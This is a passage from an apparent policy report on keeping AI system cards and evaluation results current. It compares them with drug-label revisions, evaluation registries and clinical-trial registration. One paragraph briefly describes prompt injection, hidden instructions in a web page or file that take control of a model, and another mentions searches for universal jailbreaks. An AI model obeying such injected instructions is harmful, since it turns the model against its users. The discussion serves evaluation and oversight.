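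Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented medical chatbot. Its card is at version 1.2 when users discover that they can get dangerous advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The safety team gives the problem an identifier, ASH-2025-0142. Engineers then make a second model, which screens medical questions, more sensitive to celebrity names, and they instruct the chatbot to refer questions about wellness trends to a medical professional. The developer publishes version 1.3 of the card with this history:

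| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23 July 2025 | stronger safeguards against the new hazard |
| 1.2 | 15 June 2025 | model parameters adjusted for faster responses; no safety components affected |
| 1.0 | 1 February 2025 | first public release |

The full entry for version 1.3 also lists each part of the card that changed. This is more useful than a "last updated" date, because a hospital using the chatbot could see at once that the update concerned medical advice.

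The example also has weaknesses that a real log should avoid. It skips version 1.1. The entry for version 1.3 gives no test scores from before and after the fix, so readers can't tell how well it worked, and the link to the incident report is internal. The entry for version 1.2 is more worrying because changing a model's parameters to make it faster can change its answers. Stating that no safety components were affected doesn't replace rerunning the safety tests.

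Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect automation to remove most of the work of maintaining a card. That is plausible for facts such as version numbers and safeguard settings, but test results are different because a script can copy a score into a new card without anyone repeating the test. Version 1.3 of a card could then be dated July but contain a score from February. Each result therefore needs its own test date. Every Eval Ever has an optional field for this.

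### NIST's draft guidance

In July 2026 NIST published *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard on documenting AI models and datasets. It recommends that any document a developer presents as current should match the latest version of the model, and that developers consider how to store and label older documents. If a report includes information from after the release, such as monitoring results, it should state when the developer last updated that part.

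According to the draft, the more thorough a document is, the harder it can be to keep current. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest dividing a document into components that a developer can replace one at a time, and writing it throughout development instead of at the end. Their advice fits OpenAI's situation in the summer of 2026, when it replaced some versions of GPT-5.6 after four weeks. Repeating a full system card that often would be very hard. A developer could much more easily update one page with the exact version, the main scores and any new failures, and link it to longer sections with their own dates.

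The draft requires little of this. Its basic template for models has eight main fields, and only the one that identifies the model is compulsory. Evaluation is optional, as is the field on maintenance and monitoring, so a document could conform to the template with no test results and no plan for updates. Other organisations can write stricter versions, called profiles, and the draft includes a more detailed default profile.

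The draft also covers only the model and leaves out additions such as output filters. Both fixes in Red Hat's example changed other parts of the chatbot, so a document about the model alone could have stayed the same while the product became safer.

Drug makers have a legal duty to revise their labels, but NIST's guidance is voluntary. The agency took comments until September and plans to submit a final version to the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work.

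### The cost of running tests again

New runs are the expensive part of an update. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning their whole collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The collection had more than 200,000 results in May 2026, so each result would cost about one to five dollars. At that price, a developer could afford to repeat a hundred ordinary benchmarks after every update.

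The average understates the cost of the tests that matter most to safety. The estimate leaves out agents, models that reason at length, repeated runs and human marking, which Batzner and colleagues expect to raise the cost by further orders of magnitude. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips to search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many requests. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that is more than $700,000 for one part of the testing of one model family. Not all of this was a cost of reporting, because the searches also helped OpenAI fix weaknesses. A small update would not need a search on the same scale.

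Developers can save money by using cheap tests to decide whether to run expensive ones. OpenAI classes dangerous abilities as High or, above that, Critical. It skipped the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests. OpenAI had already found that Sol was below the thresholds on the Critical tests, so it was reasonable to expect the same of Luna.

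This shortcut relies on the cheap and expensive tests ranking models in roughly the same order. The Critical tests themselves don't always rank models the same way. GPT-6 Sol narrowly outscored GPT-6 Astra on two of the four, although Astra is the more capable model overall. The shortcut is therefore safer when a model is far below a threshold than when it is close to it.

A developer could also check a minor update by repeating a small part of each test. Suppose a model gets 90% of 500 questions right before and after an update. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.9 percentage points. The check would reliably catch a collapse in performance but could easily miss a fall of two or three points. Using the same questions both times would reduce this uncertainty.

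### Baselines that shift

Rerunning tests on older models can produce scores that don't match those published at launch. When OpenAI compares a new model with its predecessors, it tests recent versions of the older models and warns that their scores may have changed, as it did in its card for GPT-5.4.

Suppose model A scored 90% at launch and a later version scores 93%. If model B then scores 94%, its report will show a one-point improvement over A, while comparing the two launch reports gives four points. Both figures can be right, because the first measures what customers gain by switching today and the second measures progress between launches. A report that gives only one should state which it is.

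The comparison is harder to interpret when the test has also changed. OpenAI handled this well for five of its alignment tests in September. It revised the tests before using them on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, then ran the new versions on Astra and published those scores in the appendix. The main text still covers Astra's performance on the old versions, so readers can see how much of any difference comes from the revision.

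Without such an overlap, a series of results breaks off. OpenAI used simulated conversations to predict how often GPT-5.5 would produce forbidden content in real use. By the time it released GPT-5.6, it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check the prediction against what had happened. OpenAI said it would make such checks a priority in future cards.

OpenAI also dropped two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions in a web page or file to take control of a model. It said in the Astra card that recent models had saturated both tests, meaning they scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. The three GPT-5.6 models had scored at least 99.9% on one test, so dropping it lost little information. They had scored between 89.7% and 94.6% on the other, and a final score for Astra would have shown readers how that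 series of results ended.

Even renaming a category can break a series of scores. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" categories and renamed "violence" as "gore". It explained both changes in a note, which is enough for a careful reader, but a program that collects the scores would need a stable identifier to link "gore" to the old "violence" series.

### Withdrawn versions and silent edits

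Nobody can retest a model that is no longer available. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new models. If a developer withdraws a version everywhere, outsiders can't ask it new questions and can work only with the results that someone saved. Saved answers to each question are far more useful than an average score, because researchers can mark them again if the marking rule is corrected.

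A model that remains available can still give different results when an evaluation is rerun. In the HELM reruns by Batzner and colleagues, the old and new scores on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, matched on only about 92% of questions. They attribute the differences to randomness in how models choose words. A small difference between old and new scores is therefore weak evidence that the developer has changed the model.

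Readers may also need the old text of a report, even when the developer logs its changes. In one log entry, OpenAI says it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores but does not give the previous ones. In another, it says it removed a plot to reduce confusion but does not describe what the plot showed. A researcher who quoted the old scores would need a saved copy of the card to show that the quotation was accurate.

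Every Eval Ever's rule against rewriting accepted records avoids this problem. But the wrong number stays in the collection, so any program that uses the data has to check for corrections first.

Developers can also change a page without announcing it, and outside archives are the main protection against this. ConductAtlas stores dated copies of OpenAI's pages with a hash of each. In early September 2026 it detected a revision to the GPT-5.5 system card page, but OpenAI had only changed some links to other safety publications. It also recorded that OpenAI had moved some system cards behind a "Load more" button on its safety page, where readers could still open them. Neither edit affected any results, so they are not evidence that OpenAI secretly rewrites its findings.

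False alarms like these are likely whenever an archive tracks a whole web page, including its menus. If developers signed the text and data of each report separately, as Red Hat proposes for its cards, an archive could ignore a new link and flag a changed score.

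## Drug labels as a precedent for updating

Drug makers have had to keep safety documents current for much longer than AI developers have. In the United States, every approved prescription drug has a label, a long document for doctors and pharmacists, not the sticker on the bottle. The manufacturer writes it, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and either can start a revision when new evidence of harm appears. Labels combine all five properties that AI reporting can have separately: agreed content, a machine-readable form, updates, a public collection and a legal duty.

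### Format and public access

The FDA introduced the present layout of drug labels in *Requirements on content and format of labeling* (2006). The current rule, in the eCFR (the government's online copy of federal regulations), lists 17 numbered sections in a fixed order. Section 4 covers contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take the drug), section 5 warnings and precautions, and section 6 adverse reactions. A manufacturer that wants an extra heading must number it within the right section, so a new warning might become 5.8. This avoids the inconsistent headings that Mamirov and colleagues found in AI model cards.

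A summary called Highlights comes before the numbered sections. It gives the date of the latest revision and lists recent major changes, so a doctor who knows an older version can quickly see what is new. Not every label follows this format, because the FDA let labels for older drugs, broadly those approved before mid-2001, keep an earlier set of headings.

Companies send their drug labels to FDA in a format called Structured Product Labeling, which FDA's *Structured Product Labeling Resources* describes as a markup standard approved by HL7, a standards body for health data. The format marks where each section begins and ends, and FDA's *Structured Product Labeling* offers a public interface that programs can use to retrieve the sections. A program can therefore collect section 5, which contains the warnings, from thousands of labels. The warnings are still prose, so comparing them takes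 further software or a human reader.

The public can read the labels on DailyMed, a website the National Library of Medicine created with FDA in November 2005. An early library announcement, *"DailyMed" Logs 500th Label*, offered to notify users when a label changed. The library's *DailyMed Overview* warns that the site shows the labels companies are currently using, which may differ from the text FDA last approved. It also says that the library does not review the labels before publication.

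### From new evidence to a new warning

A clinical trial, a published paper or reports of patients who became ill can prompt a label revision. According to a presentation from the Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI, 2022), a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction anywhere in the world must report it to FDA within 15 calendar days. Manufacturers also file periodic safety reports, usually quarterly for the first three years and yearly after that, according to *New FDA guidance explains process* from RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists.

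The manufacturer has to update the label when new information makes it inaccurate, false or misleading. Most changes of wording need FDA's approval first. The regulation on such changes, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application), makes an exception for safety. Under a procedure called "changes being effected", the manufacturer can start using a new or stronger warning as soon as FDA receives the proposed text, and FDA reviews it afterwards. The manufacturer can also use this procedure to make dosing instructions safer or to delete an unsupported claim that the drug works. It normally needs approval before it can weaken a warning or claim a new benefit.

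FDA (2008) limited the procedure to newly acquired information and required sufficient evidence that the drug caused the harm, which for the warnings section means "reasonable evidence". Without such a standard, manufacturers might list every conceivable harm to protect themselves, and doctors would struggle to find the real ones. Manufacturers also can't use the procedure to change Highlights, the summary that busy readers are most likely to see, so it may still omit a warning already added to section 5.

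Until 2007, FDA had few ways to make an unwilling manufacturer change a label. Policy & Medicine's *FDA* (2013) describes negotiations that were often long. If they failed, FDA could issue a public notice or start proceedings to withdraw the drug, but withdrawal could hurt patients who were benefiting from it. A 2007 law gave FDA the power to order a change when it learns of a serious new risk. FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft guidance, sets out the timetable.

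| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer proposes new wording or explains why no change is needed | 30 days from FDA's letter |
| FDA and the manufacturer discuss any disagreement | 30 days, unless FDA extends it |
| FDA approves the wording or orders a change | 15 days |
| Manufacturer submits the ordered wording | 15 days, or 5 days to appeal instead |

The whole process takes at most 90 days unless there is an extension or an appeal. When a risk affects several manufacturers' drugs, FDA intends to write to all of them on the same day and agree on common wording. It expects orders to be rare and publishes every one it issues.

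A manufacturer that defies an order faces fines of up to $250,000 per violation and up to $1 million for all violations in one proceeding. A large drug company could easily pay that, so the stronger threat is that it may no longer legally ship the drug.

The 90 days start only when FDA has decided that the information belongs on the label. Investigating a suspected risk can take much longer. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* points out that FDA approves hundreds of safety changes a year but does not document how its panels weigh the evidence.

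### Telithromycin and the delay in finding harm

The antibiotic telithromycin went on sale in the United States in April 2004. In January 2006 the FDA issued an advisory about severe liver injury, and in June 2006 the label gained a warning about it. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* gives these dates and also traces two other drugs whose labels did not mention the reaction in question at launch.

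| Drug and use | Reaction | On sale | First FDA advisory | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin, infections | severe liver injury | April 2004 | January 2006 | June 2006 |
| Varenicline, giving up smoking | suicidal behaviour | March 2006 | November 2007 | January 2008 |
| Exenatide, diabetes | pancreatitis | April 2005 | October 2007 | January 2008 |

FDA issued its first advisory on each drug 20 to 30 months after the drug went on sale, and the label changed two to five months after that. Most of the delay was in recognising the harm, and FDA warned the public without waiting for the revised label. It issued further advisories on varenicline and exenatide later in 2008, after their labels had been revised.

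*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* found a similar pattern for much rarer and more serious reactions, identified between 1997 and 2019. Manufacturers added 12 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind, and one ordinary warning, a median of seven years after approval. Ten of these 13 warnings came in the same year as the first published report of the reaction or the year after. The researchers chose these cases for their severity, so seven years is not a typical delay for safety problems in general.

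Slow reporting causes some of the delay. The 15-day limit starts when the manufacturer hears of a reaction, which may be long after the patient became ill. The study that traced telithromycin also examined rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug that can cause muscle breakdown. A statistical signal of this side effect appeared in FDA's reports five to seven months after the drug went on sale. If every report had reached FDA within 15 days of the reaction, the signal would have appeared four to seven months earlier.

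### How often labels need new warnings

Safety problems often emerge after approval, although the rate depends heavily on which problems researchers count. The review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about one third of new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action. It also cites an estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years.

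Studies that count any new warning give higher rates. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covered drugs for rare diseases approved between 1999 and 2018 and found that 69.2% had at least one safety-related label change or similar event over a median of 6.7 years. Only 14.5% had a severe event, nearly always a new or stronger boxed warning.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that FDA approved early on the basis of indirect signs of benefit. Of these, 36 later needed safety action, usually a new warning, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Safety action was more common among drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses (12 of 13) than among the rest (24 of 39). This may be because researchers find more harm when they look for it, but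 FDA may also have asked for safety analyses of the drugs that worried it most.

These figures support the argument that a safety document needs revision even when the product has not changed. If the FDA had not allowed labels to change after approval, a large share would have become seriously incomplete within a few years.

### Different labels for equivalent drugs

Generic drug labels are a test of whether a duty to update keeps copies of the same information consistent. A generic has the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug, and the FDA requires the generic's label to carry the same warnings. After the FDA approves a new warning for a brand that is still on the market, it usually notifies the generic manufacturers, and they should submit the same change within 30 days.

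Jon Duke of the Regenstrief Institute and his colleagues used software to extract the listed side effects from 9,105 labels on DailyMed. Indiana University School of Medicine's *Regenstrief study finds that generic drugs often have incorrect safety labeling* (2012) reports that 68% of the 1,040 drugs with labels from more than one manufacturer had discrepancies in their safety information. Most generics differed slightly, but 9% differed by more than ten side effects. Some labels were out of date or incomplete, and one contained information for the wrong drug.

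The software was 94% accurate in an earlier test, so some of the small discrepancies were probably software errors, but such errors could hardly explain all the large ones. *Study*, a summary by the consumer group Public Citizen, lists missing tables among the causes. A label can therefore lose a whole table of side effects even in a structured format, just as a valid AI evaluation record can omit an important setting. Still, the format made it much easier for Duke and his colleagues to check thousands of labels.

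The problem also occurs in Europe, where the equivalent of the label is the summary of product characteristics. *The Quality and Reliability of Information in the Summaries of Product Characteristics* cites an analysis of 31 products, more than 60% of which had significant differences between the original and generic documents. Regulators can also disagree about the same drug. *Discrepancies in listed adverse drug reactions in pharmaceutical product information* compared American and Danish documents for 40 drugs and found that only 47% of the listed adverse reactions were consistent. Another 39% appeared only in the American documents and 8% only in the Danish ones. Some of these discrepancies may reflect different rules about how much evidence is needed to list a reaction.

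Duke proposed a central list of side effects, maintained independently of the manufacturers, that every label would refer to. The same idea would suit openly downloadable AI models, which many companies host and modify. If each company keeps its own copy of the model's known failures, the copies will probably come to differ, as the generic labels did. With a central list, each company would need to document only its own changes. But modifying a model can introduce new failures or remove old ones, so the central list would only be a starting point.

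### Whether doctors notice

A correct label helps patients only if it affects what someone does. Duke said that doctors often use labels, directly or indirectly, when prescribing, and the information sheets pharmacies give patients also draw on labels. A doctor may therefore learn of a new warning without reading the label.

It is less clear how often a revision changes prescribing. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, a study of statistical methods for finding side effects, suggests that label changes probably affect prescribing only when they are important and widely communicated, but this is the researchers' judgement and they did not measure it. It is also unclear how promptly large institutions such as American health insurers revise their coverage rules after a label changes. *The timeliness of health plan drug coverage policy changes* examined this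 because little was known about it.

In interviews for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, participants warned that clinicians may ignore or misunderstand essential information if it is hard to reach or badly organised. They wanted it inside the software they already used. Few users are likely to see a warning added to page 90 of an AI model's system card, so urgent warnings probably need to appear in the product as well.

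### The Model Facts label

People working on medical AI have already borrowed the format of drug information. A team at Duke University built a model that predicted which patients would die in hospital, so that doctors could discuss goals and palliative care with them early. During planning, someone asked whether the model could also be used to decide who should go to intensive care.

Researchers at Microsoft described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at lower risk of death. These patients had survived more often because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care might have denied it to them. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) recounts this case and proposes a one-page "Model Facts" label to tell clinicians when to use a model and when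 not to.

The example label is for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The label gives the model's name, location and version, and explains how the model calculates risk and how well it performs. It also warns against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. Each hospital needs its own label with local results, because a model that works well on one population may work badly on another. Clinicians should also be able to see earlier versions and what changed.

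Sendak and colleagues had not tested whether the label improved decisions, and they did not want hospitals to adopt it immediately. By then, researchers had tested a similar format for patients, the "Drug Facts" box, in several randomised trials.

The label spread anyway. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes Duke continuing to use it. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* reports that a federal rule on health-record software cited the label several times and, from January 2025, required 31 items of information about AI products. When the government proposed removing that requirement, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. A trial of the label might have shown whether that objection was right. The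 government finalised the removal in October 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, offers a voluntary successor called the *Applied Model Card*. It has a schema, files for validating completed cards and a public registry. CHAI announced in *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025) that 36 health systems and AI suppliers were moving forward with the card.

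### How far the comparison extends to general-purpose AI

Drug labels work as well as they do partly because of conditions outside the labels themselves. General-purpose AI meets only some of these conditions.

A drug's composition stays the same unless its manufacturer deliberately changes it. The manufacturer usually needs FDA approval before it sells a drug with a new formula, though it can report minor changes in an annual report. Evidence from patients who took telithromycin in 2004 therefore still applied to the tablets on sale in 2006. AI developers replace models much faster, sometimes within weeks. If a very serious failure took seven years to discover, the model would probably no longer be in use. Its successors might share the fault, but someone would have to test them to find out. Openly downloadable models are more like drugs, because a saved copy does not change and evidence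 about it can accumulate for as long as people use it.

Under the drug rules, a manufacturer can agree with FDA in advance on the tests and pass marks that would show a certain kind of manufacturing change to be harmless. If the plan reduces the risk, FDA may allow a lighter reporting procedure for that change. AI developers could likewise publish in advance which tests they will repeat after each kind of change to a model. Readers could then see whether a developer had skipped any of them.

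Drug labels also rest on trials that FDA has reviewed. Claims that a drug works need substantial evidence, and the label must not be promotional. System cards have no such reviewer. But repeating an AI test is usually far cheaper than repeating a clinical trial, so outsiders could check many of the claims if they had access to the model.

A label is also easier to write for a product with few uses. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and the sepsis label covers one prediction in one hospital. People may use a general-purpose model for tasks as different as writing software and answering medical questions, so no single list of contraindications could cover every use. Developers could write separate short labels for common high-risk uses, such as medical advice, and companies that build products on the model could add their own.

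Liability gives drug makers another reason to update. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue a brand-name manufacturer over an inadequate warning, partly because the company could have strengthened it without waiting for FDA approval. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the court blocked similar claims against generic manufacturers because they have to copy the brand's label. Public Citizen questioned whether that defence still applied if generic labels often differed from the brand's. The weaker threat of lawsuits may be one reason generic labels fell behind, but Duke's study did not test this.

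AI developers face lawsuits too, though their duty to revise a system card after release is much less settled. Liability could even discourage candour, since a claimant could cite a card that disclosed a danger as evidence that the developer knew about it. A drug maker is less able to stay silent because it must report serious reactions whether or not the reports would help a claimant.

The "changes being effected" procedure would be easier to copy. An AI registry could let developers add a newly discovered failure at once, without waiting for a reviewer, but require an independent check before they removed a warning or claimed that a fix had worked. The check would give readers more reason to trust the removals and claimed fixes.

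Drug labels depend on a steady supply of reports about harm. AI developers potentially have better evidence than drug makers do, because conversations and agent logs can record exactly what happened. An engineer can also run the same prompt a hundred times to see how often a failure recurs, whereas a doctor can't ethically give a patient a drug suspected of causing liver failure again to see whether the liver fails. But the logs are usually private, and the developer of a downloadable model may never see what happens on other people's computers. Some harms, such as a gradual worsening of a user's mental health, would be hard to attribute to a model even with complete logs.

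To copy the 15-day rule, AI developers would need to agree on what counts as a serious and unexpected failure. A drug reaction is unexpected if the current label does not list it. A system card would therefore have to list a model's known failures clearly enough for a developer or an outsider to tell whether a failure they observed was already listed.

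## Registries of evaluation results and the example of clinical trials

Anyone can look up a current American drug label on DailyMed. No public collection covers AI evaluation results as completely, although several groups have tried to build one. Stable identifiers and rules for correction set a registry apart from a leaderboard or an archive. A leaderboard ranks models, and its operator may drop old entries when the test changes. An archive stores what people deposit, but nobody has to check a file or connect it to a later correction. Researchers who cite a score need a registry so that readers can still find the record and see whether anyone has corrected it.

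### Collecting results or registering tests

Some registries collect already published results. Others require testers to register a test before running it and add the result afterwards.

Suppose the developer of model X runs ten benchmarks and publishes the six most favourable scores. A collection of published results would include those six and omit the other four. If the developer had registered all ten tests in advance, the registry would show six results and four tests with missing results, which anyone could ask about.

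One of the EvalEval Coalition's principles for Evaluation Cards is that "Silence about a safety benchmark is itself information." This information is weak, though, because readers can't tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and disliked the result.

A developer can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions of model X, whose scores vary by chance around 71% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The best of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 76%. The record of that run could be complete and accurate in every field and still mislead readers, because it would not mention the other nine runs.

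### How the Every Eval Ever datastore works

The Every Eval Ever datastore collects results after publication. Anyone can submit a record by proposing a change to the project's files on Hugging Face. After automatic checks, a core maintainer reviews the record before adding it. Contributors can become maintainers after several contributions if the community accepts them. When maintainers cannot agree on a schema change, they decide by majority and record the dissenting views.

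Nobody may edit an accepted record. To correct an error, such as a misspelt model name, a contributor adds a new record, and the two records link to each other. If the source data were faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted and briefly explain why, but do not delete it. Researchers can therefore still recover the data behind an earlier analysis.

The maintainers also keep conflicting scores, such as the two MMLU results for LLaMA 65B. They may ask contributors for more metadata or mark a record as disputed, but Batzner and colleagues say they will not decide which of two methodologically valid runs is correct. This is sensible when both scores are right for their own set-ups, but less helpful to an official who has to act on conflicting results about a dangerous capability and would need someone to repeat the test.

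Batzner and colleagues describe the rules on corrections and retractions as a proposal, because no one had yet disputed a contribution. A smaller project, described in *Mizan* (2026), has used similar rules for its benchmark of Iraqi Arabic and civic knowledge. Its leaderboard showed two models scoring near zero on one part of the test. One of them had done worse than random guessing there but well elsewhere, which suggested a technical fault. The project publicly retracted both runs, kept the records and tested the models again. The developers of the two models had no reason to defend scores near zero, so this was an easier test of the rules than a retraction that lowered a company's score would be.

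In 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* put the datastore's size at around 229,000 results, covering more than 22,000 models and 2,200 benchmarks. In the breakdown by Batzner and colleagues, 71% of runs came from alphaXiv, a site for reading and discussing research preprints, and another 12% from Hugging Face. Google DeepMind accounted for 108 runs, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 27 sources. The datastore's scores for OpenAI and Anthropic models came from leaderboards, papers and other websites. Its coverage therefore depends heavily on what other people chose to test or copy.

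### Hugging Face Community Evals

Few people choosing a model will search a datastore of JSON files. Hugging Face launched Community Evals in February 2026, the same month as Every Eval Ever, to show scores on the pages where people download models. Each score also appears on its benchmark's leaderboard. A badge shows whether the score came from the model's author or the community, or has been independently verified.

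Benchmark owners join by adding a file that describes how to run the test. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, they must then ask the company to put the benchmark on an approved list. A score requires only the dataset, the task and the value, so it can appear on a model's page without further detail. An optional link can lead to the full record in Every Eval Ever, which may include the settings and harness version.

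The EvalEval Coalition offers a converter that creates these short entries from the coalition's own records, so far for four benchmarks. Before submitting an entry, the converter checks whether the model's page already has a score for the same test and flags any conflict. It skips models that have no page on Hugging Face, including those that developers offer only through their own services.

Anyone can propose a score for any model, but the model's author can reject the proposal or hide the result, so a developer can keep an unflattering independent score off its own page. The record would remain in Every Eval Ever, where far fewer customers are likely to look.

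The EvalEval Coalition also gives a verified checkmark to results submitted through an organisation's own Hugging Face account. The checkmark confirms who sent the score but not that the score is correct. According to the coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards*, anyone who finds a wrong number can report it through a form and cite a source.

### The closure of Papers with Code

An earlier collection of results, Papers with Code, closed despite being widely used. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in 2018 to link machine learning papers to their code, datasets and benchmark results. Both authors and outsiders could add results, and the site arranged them by task so newcomers could quickly find the best published score in a field. According to Coursera's *Papers With Code*, Facebook, now Meta, bought the site in December 2019 and closed it on 24 July 2025.

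*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) notes that the site had joined Facebook with a promise to remain a "neutral, open and free resource". The paper treats the closure as an example of a service ending because maintaining it no longer fits its owner's priorities. That explanation is plausible, but Meta's specific reasons for closing the site are unclear.

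López-Moreno and colleagues list historical benchmark tables, leaderboards and links to independent code among the losses, and consider them not fully recoverable. Part of the data survives in a final public snapshot on GitHub, which includes papers, evaluations and datasets, according to *Papers with Code · API Reference* (2026) by Codesota, a site that presents itself as a successor. Researchers can still use it to study the years before the closure, but nobody updates it.

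The day after the closure, Hugging Face announced that it would work with Meta on a replacement. López-Moreno and colleagues point out that Papers with Code accepted results from any platform, whereas Hugging Face requires the model to be publicly available on its own site. In 2026, Niels Rogge of Hugging Face's open-source team wrote that he was reviving Papers with Code. He was using AI agents to extract results from papers and build leaderboards, and checking the results himself.

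A similar loss will come at the end of 2026, when Perspective API, the standard tool for measuring how toxic a text is, shuts down. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the tool and found that some results had shifted because its owner retrained the underlying model without telling users. They published the tool's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can keep studying it.

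The Every Eval Ever datastore is also stored on a private company's servers. Because its records are ordinary files that never change, universities or government institutes could keep complete copies at little cost. Copies would preserve the existing records, but someone would still have to review new submissions and corrections.

### Why medicine registers trials in advance

Medicine adopted advance registration because researchers and companies often left disappointing trials unpublished. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014, comparing those from before and after a 2007 law on trial reporting.

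| | Before the law applied | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the registry | 65 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Trials with results in the registry | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Non-positive trials that stayed unpublished | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Non-positive trials published with a misleading interpretation | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

Before the law applied, 72 of the 101 trials (71%) were positive. All 72 appeared in journals, but ten of the other 29 never did, so a doctor could have read about only 91 of the trials. If the seven misleading articles made their drugs look effective, 79 of those 91 trials (87%) would have seemed positive.

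The US government's registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. From 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients if they wanted to publish it in a member journal. This gave researchers a strong reason to register but did not oblige them to publish anything. According to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, investigators found selective reporting even among registered trials.

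The 2007 law that let FDA order changes to drug labels also made registration a legal duty for many trials and required summary results, normally within a year of completion. The duty usually falls on the sponsor, the company or institution that starts the trial. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists the main exemptions, which include the earliest drug trials (phase 1), feasibility studies of medical devices and studies that only observe patients. The registry had more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, most of which the law did not cover.

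### What changed researchers' behaviour

The legal duty to report seems to have had a large effect. In the study of psychiatric and neurological drugs, the share of trials with results in the registry rose from 10% to 100%. The fall in unpublished trials is less certain, because only six later trials were non-positive. Even at the earlier rate of publication, there was about an 8% chance that all six would appear in journals.

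Fines probably did not cause the rise in reporting. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, FDA could not fine anyone without the detailed regulations. These took effect only in January 2017, and FDA had approved all the drugs in the study by 2014. Their makers may have complied because they had legal departments and did not want to antagonise the agency that approves their products.

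Compliance has been weaker in broader samples. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covered 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had summary results in the registry, and 19% had published no results anywhere five years after completion. By comparison, the study cites a registry reporting rate of 77% for trials under a reporting mandate. It concludes that mandates seem to help even when nobody enforces the fines, although differences between the institutions that run the trials may explain some of the gap.

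Recommendations without legal force have done much less. The World Health Organization also recommends prompt reporting, but *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only 1.6% of the trials it examined met the WHO's standard. In October 2020, 1,468 of the universities' trials, or about 90% of those due, had no summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The tracking tool counted only four of these as covered by the US law. The true number was probably higher, because the tool did not yet reflect a February 2020 court ruling that extended the law to trials from 2007 to 2017. Some of the missing results may have appeared in journals.

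Registration makes selective reporting easier to detect if someone compares the article with the registry, but it does not ensure that the published account is accurate. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the registry with articles on late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy between the two sets of results for 74% of the trials. Some discrepancies may be trivial, but the figure suggests that journals often do not check an article against the registry before publishing it.

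### Selective reporting in AI

AI developers also gain from publishing their best results. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little on why they had chosen the benchmarks they reported. The cards rarely made clear whether a developer had run other benchmarks and left them out. Readers therefore cannot rule out that the developers hid bad scores, though this does not show that they did.

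Developers can report leaderboard scores selectively. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), criticised LMArena for letting some developers test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. A related problem arose when a customised version of Llama 4 Maverick scored highly on LMArena, because the score did not describe the version that most people could use.

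AI developers can also choose the threshold for passing after seeing the result. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a testing programme, asks participants to publish their thresholds. In *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding appeal on Manifund, a software developer reports reading all 29 of the sandbox's published case studies and finding only three in which a reader could work out the rule for passing or failing. The software developer is raising money for a tool that records thresholds in advance and so has an interest in the finding, but has published the count for each document.

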